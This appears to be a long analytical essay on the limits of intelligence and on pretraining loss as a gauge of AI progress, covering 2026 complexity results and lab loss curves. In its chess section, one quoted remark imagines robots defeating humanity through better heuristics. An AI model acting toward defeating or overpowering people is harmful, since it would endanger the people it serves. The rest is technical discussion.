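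Chaotic systems present a similar difficulty, which Ord lists among the possible limits of intelligence. If small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise extend the forecast by only about 20 days. No shortcut can make up for not knowing the exact state of the atmosphere.

### Small advantages in a contest

Gwern also rejects the premise that a small advantage brings a small reward. The strongest chess program of 2016, Komodo, had a rating of 3358, while the world champion Magnus Carlsen's highest was 2882. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of

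$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(2882-3358)/400}} = 0.94$$

per game. If that means winning 94% of the games and losing the rest, it would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time.

In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that finding the best move in chess on an $n$-by-$n$ board takes exponential time in the worst case, which is a firmer result than anything known about the travelling salesman problem. Human players can still lose to machines, though, because a program such as Komodo doesn't have to play perfectly to beat Carlsen. Gwern quotes Aaronson's remark that robots wouldn't need an efficient method for every problem in NP to defeat humanity, only better rules of thumb than ours.

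Much smaller advantages can decide a long contest. A player who wins 55% of games has about an 84% chance of winning a match of 101 games and a 99.9% chance of winning one of 1,001. A shipping company with a profit margin of only a few per cent gains a lot by cutting its costs by 1–2%. This reply is strongest where rivals compete for the same prize, and weaker in fields such as medical research, where working slightly faster than others doesn't cure many more patients.

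Gwern's comparison of animal brains doesn't depend on competition in the same way. A cat has about 760 million neurons, nearly 11 times as many as a mouse, but doesn't seem 11 times as intelligent. Humans have 86 billion, 113 times as many as a cat. Each extra neuron may well have added less than the one before, but the total was enough for humans to reshape the planet and travel to the Moon. Diminishing returns to computing power are therefore compatible with very large effects.

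### Limits proved and refuted in 2026

How hard a problem is can also be uncertain. Nobody has proved that P and NP are different, so an efficient general method for the travelling salesman problem may exist. The exponential time hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026, was a stronger conjecture. It stated that any method for 3-SAT with $n$ variables needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c$ above zero. Apart from a polynomial factor, the running time of OpenAI's method is

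$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

where the $O$ hides a constant. The exponent grows more slowly than $n$, but only slightly. With logarithms to base 2 and a hidden constant of 1, it would be $0.97n$ for a million variables. Older methods for 3-SAT take about $1.31^n$ steps, or $2^{0.39n}$, so they would be much faster at that size. The new method has no practical use, as Szeider also found by calculating when it stops being an exhaustive search.

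Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model separately discovered the core of a similar method on 16 October, with no human input, while producing 14 million tokens of text.

One result that depended on the hypothesis was that no method for finding $k$ people who all know each other in a group of $n$ can do much better than trying every set of $k$ people. Such results have lost their support but may still be true, as the blog Computational Complexity points out. The refutation also gives no faster method for the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT takes too many variables. A simple translation uses one variable for each pairing of a city with a position in the route, so 40 cities need 1,600 variables.

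Two other conjectures were disproved by tiny margins. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reports that Anthropic found a method for checking whether any three of $n$ numbers add up to zero in about $n^{1.9992}$ steps. Researchers had believed that the exponent could not go below 2. For a billion numbers, this reduces the number of steps by less than 2%, even if the method has no overhead. For finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network, the exponent fell from 3 to 2.9995.

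AI systems also proved new limits. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the unique games conjecture, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). Researchers had known since 1992 that some problems are hard even to approximate if P and NP are different, and the conjecture implies sharper limits for several of them. One is dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from the 1990s guarantees at least 87.8% of the maximum, and no efficient method can guarantee more unless P equals NP. This supports Walsh's claim that approximate methods can only get so good, although a guarantee has to cover the worst case and typical networks may be easier.

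In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the claim that P ≠ NP. The proofs compare two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. For a table with $n$ rows, the determinant can be computed with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the permanent needs more than any polynomial number of these operations, at least $2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$, where $\Omega$ hides a constant factor.

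That is barely more than any polynomial. With logarithms to base 2 and a hidden constant of 1, the lower bound for a table with 1,000 rows would be about $n^{2.2}$, or three million operations. The best known method takes about $2^n$ operations, as Aaronson notes, so the number actually needed could be almost anywhere in between. The proof also covers only addition and multiplication. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, points out that a computer can also operate on the individual bits of the numbers, which might allow a shortcut, and an efficient shortcut would prove that P equals NP.

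| Claimed limit | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No program can tell whether every program will stop | Proved in 1936 |
| Perfect chess on an $n$-by-$n$ board takes exponential time | Proved in 1981 |
| The permanent needs more than polynomially many additions and multiplications | Proved in November 2026 |
| No efficient method for dividing a network can guarantee more than 87.8% of the maximum | Proved in October 2026, if P and NP are different |
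| No efficient method solves every travelling salesman problem | Conjectured; true if P and NP are different |
| 3-SAT takes exponential time | Refuted in October 2026 |

None of these changes made everyday problems noticeably easier or harder to solve, so they don't help much in forecasting what AI will be able to do. How researchers obtained them is more informative. Gwern quotes Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, who thought that people who could advance the boundary of hard mathematical problems "need never fear for lack of work". Finding a proof of a given length is, in the worst case, as hard as any problem in NP. But according to Computational Complexity, the collection that OpenAI released on 6 October contains solutions to 372 major open problems, and the AI had failed on more than 90% of the problems it received.

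## Compression as a measure of progress in AI

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, tracks AI progress by pretraining loss, the average number of bits a language model needs to encode the next piece of unseen text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he argues that modern AI methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI links the start of groundbreaking results in mathematics to a model with a loss of about 1.1 bits.

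### Why prediction is compression

A language model reads a text token by token and assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. Suppose the model gives "chocolate" a probability of 1/8 after the first three words. Recording that the next word was "chocolate" then takes 3 bits. In general, recording a token with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten.

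Arithmetic coding uses these probabilities to compress the text. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens, giving likelier tokens longer segments. It keeps the segment of the actual token, divides that among the possible second tokens, and so on. After two tokens with probabilities of 1/8 and 1/2, the remaining segment has a length of 1/16, and identifying it takes about 4 bits. Anyone with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the text. Greene (2026) notes in *Compression and Intelligence* that, on long texts, the compressed file comes within a couple of bits of the theoretical minimum for that model.

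The loss is the length of this file divided by the number of tokens $T$:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Lowering a language model's loss by 0.1 bit per token saves 100 billion bits, or 12.5 gigabytes, when the model is used to compress a trillion tokens. If the loss was 3 bits per token before, the compressed file shrinks from 375 gigabytes to 362.5.

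AI companies usually measure the loss in nats, using natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale, as $e$ raised to the loss in nats. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

### The size of the model

A file compressed with a language model can't be decompressed without that model. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang and colleagues (2023) used Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, as a compressor. Although it had trained mainly on text, it shrank images to 43% of their original size, compared with 59% for the standard format PNG, and recorded speech to 16%, compared with 30% for FLAC. At two bytes per parameter, however, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes. Someone who had to send the model along with a one-gigabyte file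 would be far better off sending the file uncompressed.

Kolmogorov complexity counts everything needed to print the text, including the model, but the parameters don't have to be sent. The receiver can start with an untrained network and the training program, decode the first batch of text, train on it, and use the improved network to decode the next batch. The total length is the training program plus the bits needed to encode each token before the network trains on it. For a trillion tokens at an average of 3 bits, that comes to 375 gigabytes plus perhaps a megabyte of code. This total is an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of the text, up to the usual constant. Companies report a different quantity, the finished model's loss on new text.

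As with gzip, the bound can be very loose. A model that hasn't learned to calculate pi uses about 3.3 bits to encode each decimal digit of pi, as it would for random digits.

Counting the model's size makes a large difference to how fast progress seems. Hutter funds a prize for compressing a billion-byte sample of Wikipedia. The decompression program counts towards the total and has to run on an ordinary computer within a time limit. Between 2020 and 2024, while OpenAI went from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, the record fell from about 117 million bytes to 111 million, or 5%.

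### Universal intelligence

Predicting text is only part of intelligence, because an agent also has to choose what to do. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed to measure an agent by how much reward it earns in every computable environment, with simple environments counting most:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is an environment, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one of 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Full reward in one 10-bit environment therefore adds as much to the score as full reward in 1,024 20-bit environments. The weights express Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, and they keep the infinite sum finite.

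Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because it contains $K(\mu)$. Legg and Joel Veness approximated it in 2011 by generating random short programs to serve as environments and testing simple learning agents in them. The more sophisticated agents scored higher, as hoped.

The dependence on a programming language is harder to deal with. A change of language hardly matters for the Kolmogorov complexity of a long string, but here an environment's weight depends exponentially on its complexity, so a difference of 100 bits changes the weight by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that one can design a language in which a very short program describes a world that rewards one agent's habits and punishes every departure from them. That agent then scores close to the maximum, however badly it would do in other environments. Leike and Hutter concluded that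 the measure is "entirely subjective". An ordinary programming language would avoid such absurd results, but the score would still depend on which one the tester picked.

### SuperARC and ARC-AGI-3

Zenil, who argued that models training on their own output must degenerate, has also helped design an intelligence test based on compression. *SuperARC* (2025), by Alberto Hernández-Espinosa, Zenil and colleagues, uses algorithmic probability, the chance that a randomly chosen program prints a given string. A string $x$ with a short program has a high algorithmic probability, roughly $2^{-K(x)}$, where $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it.

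In the test, a language model must continue sequences of digits of varying complexity or write programs that produce them. A program that just stores the sequence and prints it earns little credit, because it compresses nothing. For 010101..., a good answer is a loop that repeatedly prints "01". The researchers' own hybrid method, which searches directly for short programs, did better than the language models on short binary sequences. Newer versions of a language model were not reliably better than older ones, and the researchers attributed what progress there was to memorisation and larger training sets. They took this as further evidence that language models have fundamental limits.

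The comparison favours the hybrid method because it tests short binary sequences, which the method can look up in an enormous catalogue of what tiny programs print. The result shows that the language models of early 2025 were poor at finding short programs for arbitrary digits. The claim that they only memorise is much broader, and if it were true, they should also have failed on other unfamiliar problems.

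ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, puts an AI system into small, unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so the system has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. Humans could solve all of the environments, while frontier models scored under 1%. By November, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, and ARC Prize verified these results.

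A defender of *SuperARC* could fairly answer that developers had eight months to train their models on similar games, and that learning a game isn't the same as finding the shortest program for a sequence. But a system that can only recall its training data should do badly in environments it has never seen, even after practising on others. Even if *SuperARC* was right about the models of 2025, it was a poor guide to what their successors could do within two years.

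### From loss to a date

In *The Direct Approach* (2023), Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI based a forecast on loss. They asked how much computing it would take to train a model whose writing, at the length of a scientific paper, nobody could distinguish from a human's. They reasoned that such a model could probably do much of the work that goes into a paper.

Human writing is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect predictor would have some loss. Call this minimum the irreducible entropy $H$, and let $\Delta$ be the amount by which a model exceeds it:

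$$\text{loss} = H + \Delta$$

$\Delta$ also measures how easily a perfect judge, who knows how probable each token is for a human writer and for the model, could tell human text from the model's. When the text is human, each token adds on average $\Delta$ nats of evidence that a human wrote it. Odds of 20 to 1 take $\ln 20$, or about 3 nats, so the judge needs about $3/\Delta$ tokens. With a $\Delta$ of 0.03, that is 100 tokens. Real readers are much worse at this, so Barnett and Besiroglu included a slowdown factor.

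The remaining step is to find the computing that brings $\Delta$ low enough. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

$$\text{loss} = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{T^{0.28}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $T$ the number of training tokens. The first term is their estimate of $H$, and the other two make up $\Delta$. If developers divide their computing between parameters and tokens in the best way, ten times as much computing reduces $\Delta$ by about 30%. Reducing it tenfold takes about three million times as much.

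Because the exponent is so small, modest changes in the assumptions have very large effects. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the same kind of formula to data recovered from Hoffmann's published graph, and obtained a minimum of 1.82 and steeper slopes. The table applies both formulas to a paper of 5,000 tokens and odds of 20 to 1. The slowdown of 50 is illustrative.

| Judge | Largest $\Delta$ allowed (nats per token) | FLOP, 2022 formula | FLOP, 2024 formula |
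|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.0006 | $5\times10^{40}$ | $2\times10^{37}$ |
| Needs 50 times as many tokens | 0.03 | $4\times10^{29}$ | $6\times10^{27}$ |

The estimates differ by a factor of nearly $10^{13}$. Epoch AI's interactive version of the model added forecasts of spending, hardware and algorithms, and its median date for transformative AI was about 2033.

Barnett and Besiroglu treated the computing requirement as an upper bound, since a model might do a scientist's work without being able to imitate the scientist's prose perfectly. Events so far are consistent with that. AI systems now do original research in mathematics. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train. That is at least 60 times less than the lowest figure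 in the table. Better algorithms since 2022 explain part of the gap, and the rest is probably because useful research doesn't require perfect imitation.

### The fall in loss in 2026

For several years companies kept their frontier models' losses secret, so outsiders knew little about how they were changing. On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, measured on code from the company's own codebase that the models had not trained on. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 nats per token, which in Pachocki's view was enough for the fluent conversation of the first ChatGPT (Cornelißen 2026, *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*). GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761, and an unreleased model from November 0.732.

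The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 nats per token adds up to 150 nats over 1,000 tokens of code, so GPT-6.2 Astra gives the actual text a probability about $10^{65}$ times as high as GPT-4 does.

Most of the drop came in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR by fitting two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 after that, 7.1 times as fast. The second line covers less than a year and only a few models, so its slope is uncertain, and 机器之心 reports METR's range for the speedup as roughly 4 to 10 times.

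A formula like Hoffmann's would lead us to expect progress to slow rather than accelerate. If each tenfold increase in computing removes 30% of the loss that remains above the minimum, each further increase removes less than the last. For the loss to fall faster and faster, computing has to grow much more quickly than before, or something else has to change, such as the algorithms or the data.

The forecast depends heavily on which slope continues. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. From 0.732 in November 2026, the loss would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the recent slope, or in almost a year and a half at the old one.

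gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, proposes an undramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then solved the problem with a model known as Spud in about March 2026. That model combined two years of accumulated research, and the company also had spare computing power for larger training runs. On this account the steep line shows OpenAI catching up, and it should flatten once the backlog is gone.

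Anthropic's figures offer a way to check this. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published them on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) as a reply to Pachocki. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. But the ratio between an earlier slope and a later one doesn't depend on the units.

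In the figures 机器之心 took from Anthropic's chart, the loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or 0.020 a year. Anthropic's best unreleased model had reached 0.225 by November, a fall of 0.043 a year since April, about twice the earlier rate. This is a slightly unfair comparison of an unreleased model with released ones, which had finished training some time before they came out. Among released models, the loss fell more slowly, to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2.

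Anthropic's loss may therefore have started to fall faster, but by far less than a factor of seven. This makes gw's explanation more plausible, since a general acceleration in pretraining should have affected both companies. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the two companies test on different text and might be making progress in different areas.

### Which text, and how much is left to learn

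Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the test. Recent models train on more code, so they would get better at predicting code even if they had improved less at everything else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that this explains the curve, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little test data. He also mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, and the loss per token can rise even if the model has improved.

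Evidence from other models makes Ord's explanation less likely. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested 19 models with publicly downloadable parameters on three mixtures of recent text: web pages, code and miscellaneous data. Models that did well on one mixture tended to do well on the others, and the choice of mixture made little difference to the main result. However, scores on single datasets agreed less closely, and OpenAI's codebase is a single, unusual dataset.

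Differences in training data can skew comparisons of loss even when every model is tested on the same text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. They compared the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss on one fixed text, because a dataset that happened to resemble that text would have an advantage. At a budget of $10^{19}$ FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Comparing losses is therefore least reliable for measuring improvements in data, which may be the main source of progress.

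Nobody knows the irreducible entropy of OpenAI's code either. The loss fell from 0.904 for GPT-4o to 0.732 for the unreleased November model. That removed 57% of the reducible loss if the minimum is 0.6, but only 28% if it is 0.3. In the Direct Approach's terms, a perfect judge would need 2.3 times as many tokens as before in the first case and 1.4 times in the second. A minimum of 0.7 would mean that the loss curve was about to flatten and that Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 was partly out of reach.

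### How well loss predicts ability

Among models of a similar kind, better compression goes with better performance. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared about 30 public language models on 12 benchmarks. The correlation between a model's average benchmark score and the bits per character it needed to compress text was about −0.95, where −1 would be a perfect straight line. They matched the text to the skill, for example by comparing programming scores with the compression of code.

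Loss can also predict the scores of models that don't exist yet. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) describes a two-step forecast. The researchers used small models to predict a larger model's loss on a particular task, then converted that loss into a benchmark score. For models with 7 and 13 billion parameters after the first stage of pretraining, the forecasts were within 2 percentage points on four tasks and off by about 4 points on average across all tasks.

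The relationship weakens once developers continue training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. The loss figures are from before that stage. The table lists some of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The figures come from 机器之心.

| Model | Pretraining loss (nats per token) | Capability index |
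|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. The main reason is that o1 and o3 are reasoning models, trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, but their scores rise from 130 to 140.5.

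Forecasts of GPT-6.2 Astra's score from its loss differ widely depending on the starting model. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, with a loss 0.028 lower. Extending that line gives 178 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which is nearly right. Applying the same slope from o3, the best earlier model in the table, gives 199. The first forecast is accurate only because two errors offset each other. It leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, and it overestimates how much each further drop in loss raises the score.

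Improvements in loss and in ability have even accelerated at different times. Epoch AI found that most of its capability measures began to improve faster at around the time the first reasoning models appeared, in 2024. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Yet Epoch AI's capability index rose from 147 for o3 in April 2025 to 155 for GPT-5.2 Pro that December. In 2026 the loss began to fall several times faster, without a comparable jump in the index.

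According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which may be why the loss broke its trend while the capability indexes did not. METR offers this explanation for this second mismatch as a hypothesis, in a note that received less review than its usual reports.

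Ivanov's data allow a rough estimate of how much progress isn't reflected in the loss. He predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and its loss before reinforcement learning, which together accounted for 90% of the variation. Much of that accuracy came from the release date, so the 90% isn't evidence that loss alone is a good predictor. Among models with the same loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. So about half of the progress, with a plausible range from 35% to 75%, happened without any improvement in compression.

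The estimate matters for the proposal Pachocki made alongside his figures, that AI companies agree on common limits based partly on loss and stay above each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Ivanov calculates that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if his results carry over to the leading companies' models, which he says is far from certain.

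Kaplan objects that companies could make their loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing how they end the training run, because customers don't pay for a low loss. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has an infinite loss on ordinary text but may be as capable as any other. If companies adopted limits on loss, the published curve would become less reliable for forecasting, since every company near a limit would have a reason to report a higher loss.
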